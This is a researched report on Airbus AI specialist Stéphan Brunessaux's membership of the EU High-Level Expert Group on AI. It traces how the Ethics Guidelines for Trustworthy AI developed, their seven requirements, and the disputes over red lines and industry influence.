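# Stéphan Brunessaux and the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI

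## Brunessaux, Airbus and the expert group

Stéphan Brunessaux is an artificial intelligence specialist at Airbus Defence and Space, the division of the European aerospace company Airbus that makes military aircraft, satellites and related systems. The Policy Center for the New South's profile *Stéphan Brunessaux* lists him as Senior Expert in Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics, based in Élancourt, near Paris. In the second half of 2018 he joined the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), a body of nominally 52 members that the European Commission had set up to advise it. He later co-wrote an Airbus white paper that applied the group's checklist to a planned combat aircraft.

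The group's best-known product is its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the Guidelines), a voluntary document dated 8 April 2019 for anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI systems. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) repeats the definition of trustworthy AI as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The group broke this definition down into seven requirements, from human oversight to accountability.

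Brunessaux was not one of the group's original members in June 2018, but he had joined by 18 December of that year, when the group released its first draft. According to the group's coordinator, every member signed the final text. Very little of Brunessaux's own work in the group is public, and it is unknown what he argued for in the meetings or which passages, if any, he drafted.

### How the Commission set up the group

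The Commission's AI strategy of April 2018 had three parts: more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and a suitable ethical and legal framework. By then several governments, including Denmark, Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom, were starting or planning their own ethics initiatives. Nathalie Smuha (2019) explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that this bothered the Commission because a company operating across the single European market could not tell which set of principles to follow. The Commission therefore wanted one European framework that was more practical than another list of values. Smuha coordinated the expert group for the Commission, so her paper is an insider's account and at points a defence.

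The group's two main tasks were to write the Guidelines, for people who build and use AI systems, and to make policy and investment recommendations to EU institutions and national governments. It delivered the recommendations in June 2019, and the European Commission then extended the group's mandate by a year. The group finished in July 2020, when it presented the final version of its self-assessment questionnaire, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI).

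Recruitment began in March 2018. DG Connect, the responsible European Commission department, planned for up to 30 members in its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, but appointed 52. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society organisation that won a seat, put the number of applications at about 500. Applicants had to show competence in AI or a related field, such as law, ethics or consumer protection, and DG Connect aimed for a balance of expertise and interests. Members received travel expenses but no pay.

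The call distinguished several kinds of member, and the distinction matters for anyone who wants to know in what capacity an Airbus employee sat at the table:

- Type A members were individuals whom DG Connect appointed in a personal capacity. They had to act independently and in the public interest, and they had to file a declaration of interests.
- Type B members were individuals who represented an interest common to several stakeholders. They could not speak for a single company.
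- Type C members were organisations, companies included. The organisation held the seat and nominated a person to fill it, and DG Connect could turn the nominee down.

Public bodies could also take part, under a separate category that did not go through the call. AlgorithmWatch is an example of the third arrangement. It described itself as an institutional member, represented by Lorena Jaume-Palasí. Brunessaux would have been obliged to act independently of Airbus if he had held a Type A seat. In a Type C seat, he would have been the delegate of Airbus, which would itself have been the member.

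### When he joined, and in what capacity

The group first met in Brussels on 27 June 2018. The European Commission's *The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) lists 44 members as attending and 8 as sending apologies. These 52 people were the full group, and Brunessaux was not among them. *europa.eu AI* (2018), a blog post that reproduces the Commission's membership page as of 20 July, lists the same 52 people, so he had apparently not joined by then either.

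The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (December 2018) ends with a list of members that includes "Stéphan Brunessaux, Airbus", so he joined between 20 July and 18 December 2018.

Comparing the July and December lists narrows down whom Brunessaux replaced. Raoul Mallart of the French network company Sigfox, Reinhard Stolle of the carmaker BMW and Jaume-Palasí of AlgorithmWatch had left, while Brunessaux and Chiara Giovannini of the consumer organisation ANEC had joined. The December list therefore has 51 names, although the draft's introduction still refers to "the 52 of us". Replying to a question from the European Parliament, Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, explained that the Commission replaced departing members from a reserve list and chose, where possible, someone with a similar profile from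 a similar constituency.

If the Commission followed that method here, Giovannini took over the civil society seat and Brunessaux one of the two company seats. This is a guess, though a fairly safe one, and it doesn't settle whether Brunessaux replaced Mallart or Stolle. Stolle had sent apologies for the June meeting, but so had seven others, all of whom were still on the list in December.

The reserve list also makes it less certain when Brunessaux's involvement began. Under the *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, people on the list were invited to the group's workshops. *1st workshop EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Benelux AI association BNVKI, reports that some of them attended the one on 20 September 2018. If Brunessaux came off that list, he could have attended the workshop before he became a member, though there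 is no evidence that he did.

His arrival did change the mix of industries. The companies on the July list sold software, telecoms, chips, cars, insurance, banking and medicines, among other things, but none of them made aircraft. The discussion of military AI began before he joined. According to the minutes, participants at the June meeting had already raised concerns about the use of AI in military systems and talked about setting limits, so the discussion was not prompted by the presence of a defence company's employee.

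His type of appointment remains unconfirmed. The December draft prints "Airbus" beside his name, but it gives an affiliation for nearly everyone, including university professors, so this does not settle the question. Better evidence comes from a short presentation Brunessaux gave at an industrial AI forum in France on 8 October 2020 (Brunessaux 2020, *Artificial Intelligence @ Airbus Defence and Space*). One slide is a table of eleven committees and working groups under the heading "Examples of Airbus DS representation in AI committees". The table lists the AI HLEG first, ahead of two bodies that work on AI in aviation (EUROCAE's WG-114 and SAE's G-34), several European and national industry groups, and the industrial college of the French AI association.

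The heading suggests that he, or at least his division, regarded the seat as the company's, which fits a Type C appointment better than a Type A one. But the corporate slide was meant to show how well connected Airbus Defence and Space was, and a company might well count an employee's personal appointment as representation too. The group had also ended three months before the talk. The rest of the presentation covers the division's uses of AI and its partnerships. He put nothing on the slides about the group's debates or his part in them.

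The Commission's files should establish whether Brunessaux sat as an individual or represented an organisation. The group's rules require DG Connect to publish, on the Commission's register of expert groups, which members sit in a personal capacity and which organisations have sent representatives. EU Monitor's copy of the register entry, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), covers the group's mission and tasks but has no membership data. In March 2026 the researcher Manon Sebah asked the Commission for the members' declarations of interest and the internal selection papers. *AI HLEG Declarations of Interest and internal administrative files*, the record of that correspondence, shows that DG Connect eventually replied with several batches of attachments. Since the call required a declaration only from Type A applicants, a declaration in Brunessaux's name would be strong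 evidence that he sat as an individual.

### What signing meant

The group's rules required it to adopt its reports by consensus "as far as possible". If consensus failed, a simple majority would decide, and members who voted against or abstained could have their reasons annexed to the report. Smuha describes a broader right to dissent, under which any member could decline to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead. She reports that all the members signed and that the group adopted the Guidelines by consensus. She was in a good position to know, and a dissent would have been hard to hide because the rules provided for attaching it to the document.

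This implies that Brunessaux signed the text, assuming he did not leave the expert group between December 2018 and the text's adoption the following spring. Nothing indicates that he did, and the 2020 slide suggests he stayed.

Brunessaux's signature is limited evidence of his views. The group issued the December draft "without prejudice to the individual position of its members on specific points". Smuha notes that the first page of the final Guidelines carries a similar statement that members do not necessarily agree with every sentence, and she takes this to mean that the consensus covered the document as a whole. A signatory supported the overall framework, but he may have disliked particular paragraphs, or thought them too weak, and signed anyway because the package was acceptable.

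No member dissented, so Brunessaux did not formally object to the document, but this does not show that he or the other members were content with every compromise in it. Some members disagreed sharply with one another until the end. Smuha recalls that in the last hour of its last meeting before adoption, the group was still arguing over whether to mention the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning hypothetical machines that could learn any intellectual task a human can.

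### What nobody can attribute to him

The drafting arrangements are partly public. By October 2018 the group had divided its work among subgroups, most with two rapporteurs who led the writing. Four subgroups worked on the Guidelines: core values, implementation, a checklist based on use cases, and "red lines", or uses of AI that the Guidelines might rule out. Eight more worked on the policy recommendations. *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), the High-Level Expert Group on AI's slides for the Helsinki meeting, lists the rapporteurs by first name. No Stéphan is listed, though Brunessaux may not yet have been a member.

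The slides for the Brussels meeting a month later, on 8 November, are also titled *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018). On the closing slide, the organisers asked everyone to join the core writing team of two subgroups. If Brunessaux was a member by then, the request applied to him, but the slides do not list who joined which team. Eight of the twelve subgroups were working on the recommendations, so a member could have joined two teams without writing any of the Guidelines.

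Brunessaux's attendance is also unclear. Smuha counts nine meetings before the group adopted the Guidelines. Brunessaux was not at the first. Four took place in 2019, after his name had appeared on the December draft, and he was presumably entitled to attend all of them. The rules required an attendance list at every meeting, but no list showing him at any of these four has been found.

Little can be inferred from his silence, either. The rules made the group's deliberations confidential unless a majority of members, with DG Connect's agreement, voted to open them. Still, at the first meeting Commission staff strongly encouraged members to write blog posts about their work for the European AI Alliance, the online forum attached to the group. Brunessaux may have written or spoken about the group, perhaps in French and for an engineering audience, but no such account of its debates has surfaced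 so far.

The surviving documents give no basis for crediting Brunessaux with any sentence of the Guidelines, any of the seven requirements, or any change the group made between the December draft and the final text. They also don't show whether he opposed or defended the red lines, or whether he carried instructions from Airbus on military uses of AI. He may have contributed a great deal, but these documents are not the kind that would show it.

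Smuha gives a reason not to fill this gap from his employer's interests, or from what the industry members as a bloc (23 of the final 50, by Breton's count) are supposed to have wanted. She writes that members often did not divide by stakeholder group on the most controversial points. Her examples are artificial general intelligence and the principle of beneficence, the idea that AI should actively do good. She does not mention military AI there, and members may have split more predictably on that subject.

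## From the December 2018 draft to the seven requirements

### Who led the drafting

Matching the first names on the High-Level Expert Group on AI's Helsinki slides with the member list in the December draft identifies the two rapporteurs of each subgroup that worked on the Guidelines:

| Subgroup | Rapporteurs |
|---|---|
| Core values | Aimee van Wynsberghe (TU Delft) and Nicolas Petit (University of Liège) |
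| Implementation | Virginia Dignum (Umeå University) and Jean-François Gagné (the AI company Element AI) |
| Checklist | Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl (the trade association DigitalEurope) and Saskia Steinacker (the drugs and chemicals company Bayer) |
| Red lines | Thomas Metzinger (University of Mainz and the European University Association) and Urs Bergmann (the online retailer Zalando) |

Brunessaux was not one of them. Nozha Boujemaa of the French research institute Inria, a vice-chair of the group, coordinated the four teams. Half of the rapporteurs were academics and half came from industry, but only academics led the work on core values and only people from industry led the checklist. Other members also wrote, and the whole group commented on the combined text, so neither side necessarily controlled the chapter it led.

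The subgroups had to deliver their first sections by 21 October, less than two weeks after the Helsinki meeting, and fill the gaps by 16 November. The group planned to agree on a draft at a meeting on 13 and 14 December. In November the organisers were still asking for "more written contributions", according to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's slides for that month. A member who joined that late would have found the document's structure already in place.

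### The December draft

The Helsinki slides divided what the High-Level Expert Group on AI then called "trusted AI" into intent and implementation, and the group kept this division when it defined trustworthy AI in the December draft. Under that definition, AI should have an "ethical purpose", which meant respecting fundamental rights, applicable regulation and core principles and values. It should also be technically robust and reliable, because people with good intentions can still cause harm if they have not mastered the technology.

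The group started from the fundamental rights in the EU's treaties and its Charter, derived ethical principles from them, and then looked for more concrete values to put those principles into practice. Its worked example begins with the right to human dignity. If every person has inherent worth, people should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. The value that protects this freedom is informed consent.

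The draft has five principles:

- beneficence, or doing good
- non-maleficence, or doing no harm
- autonomy, which here means that people keep control over their own lives when they deal with AI
- justice, which covers bias, the distribution of benefits and harms, and redress
- explicability, which means that people can understand and audit a system and know what its developers intend.

The group took all five from AI4People, a project that had surveyed earlier sets of AI principles. The first four come originally from a medical ethics textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Four members of the expert group (Luciano Floridi, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi) also co-wrote the AI4People paper, so it is not surprising that the list carried over unchanged.

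The group derived ten requirements from the principles and listed them alphabetically to stress that they were equally important. A preliminary list of questions followed, such as whether a self-learning system has a "stop button". For the final version, the group intended to adapt these questions to four uses of AI, none of them in aviation or defence: medical diagnosis and treatment, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement.

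### The consultation

The public consultation opened with the draft's release on 18 December 2018. Research Professional News' *Input sought on AI ethics* (2018) gave 18 January as the closing date, but the consultation ran until 1 February 2019 and drew more than 500 comments, according to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's page on the draft. Member state representatives gave their views at a meeting on 22 January.

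Anyone could comment, including people who did not belong to the European AI Alliance. The Commission published responses only with the respondents' consent, and some appeared anonymously, so not finding Airbus or an aerospace and defence association in the published file would not prove that they had not replied. Members of the expert group did not need the online form because they could raise points at their own meetings.

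Smuha recalls that most commenters welcomed the draft as a good start, but some of their wishes were incompatible. Some found the tone too negative about AI, and others too optimistic. Other requests were easier to act on, such as a closer fit between the chapters, more attention to the context in which a system is used, and advice for cases where two principles conflict. Commenters also thought the slogan "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" too narrow, since people in Europe need the same protection from systems built elsewhere.

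### What changed in the final text

*EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy, described the final version as more streamlined, with many of the same core elements. That is a fair description of the general design, but several changes were substantial.

The final Guidelines have four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. The draft called prevention of harm "non-maleficence" and fairness "justice". The group dropped the draft's principle of beneficence after a debate that Smuha counts among its most controversial. She does not explain why the opponents of beneficence won. One possible reason is that the principles are meant as ethical imperatives, and it is much harder to require doing good than avoiding harm. Harmless accounting software, for example, would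 arguably fail a duty to improve the world. Some of the content of beneficence survived in a new requirement on societal and environmental wellbeing and in a closing section with examples of beneficial uses.

Numerous commenters objected that the draft's definition of trustworthy AI mixed up law and ethics. Its first component, "ethical purpose", covered both obeying regulations, which is compulsory, and respecting ethical principles, which may not be. At worst, a company could present compliance with the law as a moral achievement, or offer voluntary principles as a substitute for new laws, a tactic critics call "ethics-washing". In response, the group set up a small legal task force to review the text. It split the first component in two, so the final definition of trustworthy AI became lawful, ethical and robust. It also separated fundamental rights as enforceable law from fundamental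 rights as moral entitlements. These changes answered the objection about wording quite well, but the group gave little guidance on the new "lawful" component and mostly took compliance with existing law for granted.

The December draft had a section on "potential longer-term concerns" with three examples: AI systems that have subjective experiences, AI systems that make and act on their own moral judgments, and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. Its footnotes warned that conscious machines might suffer in large numbers, artificial moral agents might make it harder to hold humans responsible, and a system that kept redesigning itself might lose the values its designers had given it. The draft conceded that the probability might be very low, but said the possible harm was serious enough to justify research.

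In a note in the draft, the group told readers that its members had not agreed on this section and asked for their views. The consultation did not settle the matter, because the commenters were as divided as the members. According to Smuha, most people in the group accepted that someone should assess long-term risks, but they could not agree on whether these particular developments were real risks. The final text is a compromise that keeps a short passage calling for regular assessment of long-term concerns but moves the examples to a footnote, with a remark that many people consider them unrealistic.

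The group combined eight of the draft's ten requirements in pairs to make four, kept the other two largely unchanged, and added one. The table follows Smuha's list of the requirements' sub-parts.

| Final requirement | Sub-parts | Requirements in the December draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights; human agency; human oversight | Governance of AI autonomy; respect for human autonomy |
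| Technical robustness and safety | Security against attacks; general safety, with a plan for failures; accuracy; reliable and reproducible results | Robustness; safety |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy; quality and integrity of data; access to data | Respect for privacy; data governance |
| Transparency | Traceability; explainability; communication | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoidance of unfair bias; accessibility and universal design; stakeholder participation | Non-discrimination; design for all |
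| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Sustainability and environmental friendliness; social impact; society and democracy | None |
| Accountability | Auditability; minimisation and reporting of negative impact; trade-offs; redress | Accountability |

### The requirements in an engineer's work

Suppose an engineer is building software for airlines that reads sensor data and maintenance records and flags parts, such as hydraulic pumps, that are likely to fail soon. A mechanic then inspects each flagged part and decides whether to replace it. Most of the requirements have a fairly clear meaning in this invented example.

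Human agency and oversight means that the mechanic can overrule the software, either by keeping a pump it has flagged or by replacing one it has passed. The December draft already provided that people at work should be free to deviate from a system's recommendation. If the interface lets the mechanic accept a flag with one click but requires a form and a manager's signature to reject it, the mechanic will soon stop rejecting flags. Fundamental rights would be at issue if the airline used the record of rejected flags to discipline staff.

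For technical robustness and safety, the engineer has to consider that someone might tamper with the sensor readings or that a sensor might break. The draft suggests that a system in trouble could switch from statistical methods to fixed rules or ask a human before continuing. Here, that could mean going back to inspections at fixed intervals. The engineer needs at least two measures of accuracy, because a missed failure is far worse than a false alarm and a single average would not distinguish the two. Reproducibility means an independent tester who runs the same data under the same conditions gets the same flags.

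Privacy is relevant even to pumps, because maintenance records contain the names of mechanics and sometimes their mistakes. The draft said that nobody should use data against the people who provided it. This has a practical benefit as well as a moral one, since mechanics who expect punishment will record fewer errors and the data will get worse. On data quality, the draft warned against having images of the same person in both the training and test data. The engineer faces the same problem with aircraft. If records from one aeroplane are in both sets, the software can learn its quirks, and the test results will overstate how well the software performs on a new aeroplane.

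Transparency has three parts that are easy to confuse. Traceability means keeping a record of the data, the training method and the readings behind each flag, so that an investigator can later reconstruct how the software produced it. Explainability means being able to give the reason for a flag, for instance that the pump's vibration had risen over the last twenty flights. Communication means telling mechanics what the software can and cannot do, including how often it is wrong.

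The requirement on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness is harder to apply here, because a pump can't suffer discrimination. But the software may work badly for a small airline with old aircraft if most of the training data comes from large airlines with new ones. Whether this is unfair bias or only poor accuracy is debatable. The other sub-parts are easier to apply. A colour-blind mechanic should be able to read the warnings, and the engineer should consult mechanics before finishing the design.

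Under societal and environmental wellbeing, the engineer would look at how much energy the software uses, how many good parts airlines throw away because of false alarms, and whether mechanics lose the skill to find faults themselves. The sub-part on society and democracy hardly applies here. Finally, accountability means that auditors can examine the system, staff can report problems without risk to themselves, and an airline has some remedy if a faulty flag grounds an aircraft.

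### When two requirements conflict

The engineer cannot maximise all of this at once. A complex neural network might catch more failing pumps than a simple model but give no intelligible reason for its flags, so accuracy would conflict with explainability. A detailed log of who inspected which part makes accidents easier to trace but also makes staff easier to monitor.

In December the group had acknowledged such tensions and advised developers to document them, but it offered "no set way" to resolve them beyond going back to the underlying rights and involving an ethics expert. The final Guidelines have a section on trade-offs, which treats some rights and principles, including human dignity, as absolute and forbids balancing them against other goals. If developers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system "should not proceed in that form".

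This is stricter than anything in the draft on the subject, but it will rarely settle an ordinary engineering question. Both versions of the pump software are probably acceptable, provided a mechanic checks the result. The engineer still has to decide how many extra detected failures are worth the loss of an explanation, and the passage contains no formula for that. The company also judges for itself whether its trade-off is acceptable.

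### Vagueness and the lack of enforcement

In *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, Reinhardt (2022) makes the more basic objection that "trustworthiness" has become an umbrella term for everything people consider good and risks turning into a buzzword that researchers cannot apply. She reviewed roughly 100 AI ethics documents, including the expert group's, and found no single principle that all of them linked to trustworthiness. She also points out that people need trust only where they are uncertain, so more transparency may reduce the need for trust instead of building it.

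The seven requirements are open to the first of these criticisms. If the pump software were accurate, safe and well documented but used a lot of electricity, few mechanics would call it untrustworthy, yet it could fall short on sustainability. Reinhardt also complains that guidelines rarely consider conflicts between their principles, but this is less fair to the final Guidelines, which include the passage on trade-offs.

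Smuha, writing three years before Reinhardt, addresses the general worry about abstraction. She explains that the group wanted to go beyond principles so that adherence to the Guidelines would not become an empty public relations exercise. Its main tool for this was the list of assessment questions. The group had wanted to try the list out on its four use cases before publication but ran out of time. Instead, it persuaded the Commission to hold a trial afterwards, from June to December 2019, with an online survey and in-depth interviews. The trial was a sensible response to vagueness, but the most practical part of the Guidelines was still untested when they were published.

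Other critics objected that the Guidelines were not binding. Smuha considers this complaint misplaced, or at least addressed to the wrong people, since the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines and expert groups have no power to make law. She adds that many EU laws already applied to AI, that the Commission was reviewing several of them, and that it had never announced a pause in new regulation. She thinks ethics and law are both necessary and that neither can replace the other. Her argument defends the group well but the arrangement as a whole less well, because a company that ignored the parts of the Guidelines that went beyond existing law faced no penalty.

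### From the Guidelines to the AI Act

The group did not think voluntary guidance was enough. Smuha reports that in its policy recommendations of June 2019, the group asked the EU to consider compulsory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a law that sorts uses of AI by risk and attaches duties to the riskier ones. The Commission says the seven requirements guided its legislative work on AI.

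The resemblance is clearest in the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover data governance, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These rules do not cover environmental wellbeing, which the Act leaves largely to voluntary codes of conduct. Recital 27 of the Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, cites the Guidelines, lists all seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles" and recommends them as a basis for codes of conduct. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own.

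The Act's bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Most of the rest, including many of the high-risk rules, was originally due to apply from August 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in some cases until August 2028. Which of them bind a company in late 2026 therefore depends partly on what happens to that proposal.

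The Act may affect the pump software only indirectly. It leaves AI safety components of certified civil aircraft mostly to aviation safety law, but requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law.

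## The dispute over red lines and industry influence

Thomas Metzinger, a University of Mainz philosopher who helped write the Guidelines and co-led the red lines subgroup, is one of their sharpest critics. He attacked the text in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* within a day of its release. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* reprints parts of his article. He calls the Guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and the notion of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", since only people can be trustworthy. He also calls the text the best in the world on its subject. In a 2021 interview with the German academic magazine *Forschung & Lehre*, he said the basic European idea was exactly right. If nobody can trust American and Chinese technology, he argued, trustworthiness could be Europe's selling point.

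Metzinger's main complaint was about industry. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2019) quotes him as writing that industry "organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time" and so delays regulation. Häggström had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not use, and shared his disappointment.

Critics of the group have made three complaints, and each needs its own evidence. They say that business had too many seats, that industry members got the prohibitions removed, and that technology companies were funding academics who should have been independent.

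### How many members came from business

In *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), the news site EUobserver counted 26 business representatives among 56 members. Metzinger's (2019) slides for a European Parliament seminar in March 2019 give lower figures, as does Breton's (2022) answer to Parliament on behalf of the Commission. In *No red lines* (April 2019), the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted both with and without lobby associations.

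| Source of the count | Business | Academia | Civil society | Public bodies | Total | Business share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger | 23 | 19 | 10 | Not separate | 52 | 44% |
| Klöver and Fanta, with lobby associations | 26 | Not given | 10 | Not given | 52 | 50% |
| Breton, final membership | 23 | 17 | 6 | 4 | 50 | 46% |
| EUobserver | 26 | 21 | 6 | 3 | 56 | 46% |

EUobserver does not explain its total of 56, but it probably counted everyone who had ever belonged to the group. The group started with 52 people, and Brunessaux and Chiara Giovannini had joined by December 2018, bringing the number who had held a seat to 54. Two more replacements would make 56. Counting past members would also explain why EUobserver names both Airbus and BMW as members, although BMW's employee had left by the time Brunessaux's name first appeared on a list.

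The exact total matters little, because the business share barely changes. Business was the largest bloc in every count but never had more than half the seats. *Laying down the law on AI*, a response by Access Now, a digital rights organisation that had a seat in the group, slightly overstates the business share by referring to "a majority of business representatives". But Access Now was right that civil society had only a handful of seats. Metzinger's figure of ten is higher than Breton's six, probably because it includes the public bodies.

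Some of the categories are also debatable, and a count by seats doesn't show when one company is linked to several of them. Klöver and Fanta point out that the software company SAP had an employee in the group and belonged to the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, which had its own seat. They add that the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was on SAP's supervisory board.

It is hard to say how far this departed from the original plan. The European Commission's call for applications set a maximum of 30 members but no quotas. EUobserver reports, without giving numbers, that internal documents provided for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones. Thiébault Weber of the European Trade Union Confederation told the site that his organisation joined only after one of its member unions gave up a seat.

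Breton's defence is that the group had to advise on investment as well as ethics, and therefore needed companies of different sizes from different sectors. This is a decent reason for having many companies, but it doesn't explain why consumers, workers and rights organisations together got six seats in a group of about 50. The Commission gave a similar answer about the shortage of ethicists (Metzinger counted four philosophers), telling EUobserver that the work "didn't only focus on ethics". Metzinger and a fellow member, Mark Coeckelbergh, were unconvinced, and in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?* they ask whether the ethicists had been only a fig leaf.

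### How red lines became critical concerns

The number of business members in the group does not show what they did there. The red lines are the main test of industry influence because their earlier wording can be compared with the published version.

The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to propose uses of AI that Europe should rule out. According to Klöver and Fanta, Metzinger and Bergmann organised several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic facial recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are machines.

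A leaked early draft had a section headed "Red Lines for the application of AI", listing applications that "should not happen on EU-territory", according to *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* by the law firm Freshfields. The draft that the group published on 18 December 2018 had a milder section on "critical concerns" instead. The members had not agreed even on this version, according to *European Commission Proposes Ethical Guidelines for AI* (2019) by another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine.

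The heading therefore changed before the public consultation, so the commenters can't have caused the change, though some of them liked it. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*, a repost of a WIRED article from May 2019, quotes a Microsoft executive who praised the group for calling these uses "concerns" and not "red lines". Microsoft had no seat of its own in the group, though it belonged to DIGITALEUROPE. Its comment shows what one large technology company wanted.

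Metzinger gives his fullest account of the episode in the EUobserver article. He says the subgroup had already met several times when Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, told him to remove the word "non-negotiable" from the text, and that industry members then gave the group an ultimatum: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving." Neither "non-negotiable" nor "red lines" appears in the final Guidelines.

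The final text kept most of the subjects on the list but dropped the instruction not to build or use them. Smuha mentions covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons among its critical concerns. In his slides, Metzinger gives the group some credit for the passage on unacceptable trade-offs. But developers apply that passage themselves, whereas a red line is set in advance by someone else.

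### How strong the evidence is

Other evidence supports the core of Metzinger's account. The leaked draft confirms that the wording changed, and another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also blames industry for the change. She told Klöver and Fanta that industry members played down the risks of AI throughout, and that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE and a former IBM executive, made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta and did not respond to EUobserver. There is no known public reply from Ala-Pietilä to Metzinger's account.

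The threat to leave deserves less weight. Only Metzinger reports it, three years after the event, and he does not name the people who made it. Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed him and other members in 2019, also describe a threat to withdraw, but they attribute it to two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, who objected to the section on long-term risks. Both threats may well have happened, since 50 people argued for nine months. But one opponent's recollection of a threat by an unnamed group is not enough to attribute it to any particular company.

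No source found for this report links Brunessaux to the ultimatum or names Airbus as one of the companies behind it. He may not have been a member when the argument began. His name first appears on a list in the December draft, where the heading had already changed.

Smuha defends the group partly on procedure, arguing that no stakeholder group could impose its views on the others because the members had to adopt the text by consensus. This is a good answer to the charge that industry dictated the Guidelines, but a poor one to Metzinger's complaint that industry members blocked something, since a consensus rule makes blocking easier. The fallback of a majority vote would not necessarily have helped him. If Klöver and Fanta's count of 26 out of 52 is right, a united business bloc could have denied any proposal a majority without outside votes.

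The same rule also protected the other side. Metzinger, Pachl and Access Now's representative, Fanny Hidvegi, could each have refused to sign and published a dissent, but by Smuha's account nobody did. Presumably they thought signing a weak text was more useful than protesting, which fits Metzinger's description of the result as a compromise he was "not proud" of.

Smuha also says that members often did not divide by stakeholder group on the most controversial points. The threat by Dignum and Floridi supports her claim in the case of long-term risks, where academics were on both sides. Members did not divide strictly by group on the red lines either, since Bergmann came from industry and had helped draw up the list. But Smuha does not include the red lines among her examples, and Metzinger and Pachl both remember industry pushing in one direction. Her observation is a reason to doubt that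 a business bloc ran the whole process, but it is weak evidence against Metzinger and Pachl's account of this dispute.

Large technology companies also lost some arguments. EUobserver's sources recall that Google's representative, Jakob Uszkoreit, proposed copying part of Google's ethics guidelines into the group's text. The members refused. Sabine Köszegi of the Technical University of Vienna said there was nothing wrong with the wording, but that Google's conduct made people angry. The members also decided, after a heated discussion, not to use Google Docs for their drafts. Neither decision harmed industry much, so they are weak evidence about what happened when more was at stake.

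In *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) argue from the text of the guidelines that "trustworthy AI" works as an "empty signifier", a term open enough for lawyers, ethicists and companies all to read their own aims into it. Such a term can hold a coalition together, but in their reading industry's demands prevail. They treat ethics and industry as two distinct camps, though they admit that the boundary is blurred in practice. They may well be right about whom the wording favours, but their analysis can't establish who put it there. Academics anxious to have companies adopt a voluntary document might have written much the same thing.

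### Academics with technology company funding

EUobserver found that at least nine of the academic and civil society members belonged to institutions, including the Technical University of Munich, TU Delft and Inria, that had funding ties to large technology companies. If many of the academics depended on such companies, the figures in the table understate industry's influence.

This test is very broad, because a university can take money from Google for one laboratory without affecting a professor who works elsewhere in the university. Köszegi's university is on EUobserver's list, and she is one of the people who described the resistance to Google's proposal. Access Now also takes money from technology companies, but it criticised industry's dominance of the group and campaigned for red lines.

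The ties of two members were closer:

- Floridi headed the Digital Ethics Lab at Oxford, which Google and Microsoft funded. He declared direct funding from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles that came out while he was in the group. In 2019 he also joined Google's advisory council on AI, which the company scrapped a week after announcing it.
- Andrea Renda held the "Google Chair of Digital Innovation" at the College of Europe from 2017 to 2020, a period that covers the whole of the group's existence. He also worked at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank whose corporate members include Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

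Both men denied any conflict of interest. Floridi told EUobserver that he did all his research and advisory work "with full academic freedom and without influence from funders." Renda said that he had acted as an independent member, and that Google had played no part in choosing him for the chair and had never interfered in his work. Facebook's parent company, Meta, said it did not tie its contributions to particular positions or results.

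These answers address the crude version of the charge, that academics say what a company wants because it pays them. EUobserver offers no evidence of that. In the same article, Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto makes a subtler point, which could be right even if Floridi and Renda are entirely truthful. He says money need not change anyone's mind, because academics who are critical of large technology companies are less likely to apply for posts that these companies fund. Those who do apply are sincere, and the funding gives their views more weight in universities and policymaking than they would otherwise have.

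The Commission could have settled some of this dispute by publishing the members' declarations of interest, but it refused EUobserver's request for them because they contained personal data. Breton says the Commission scrutinised the declarations of everyone who applied in a personal capacity, but does not say what it found. Company representatives did not have to file a declaration, presumably because their interest was obvious.

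### The June 2019 recommendations

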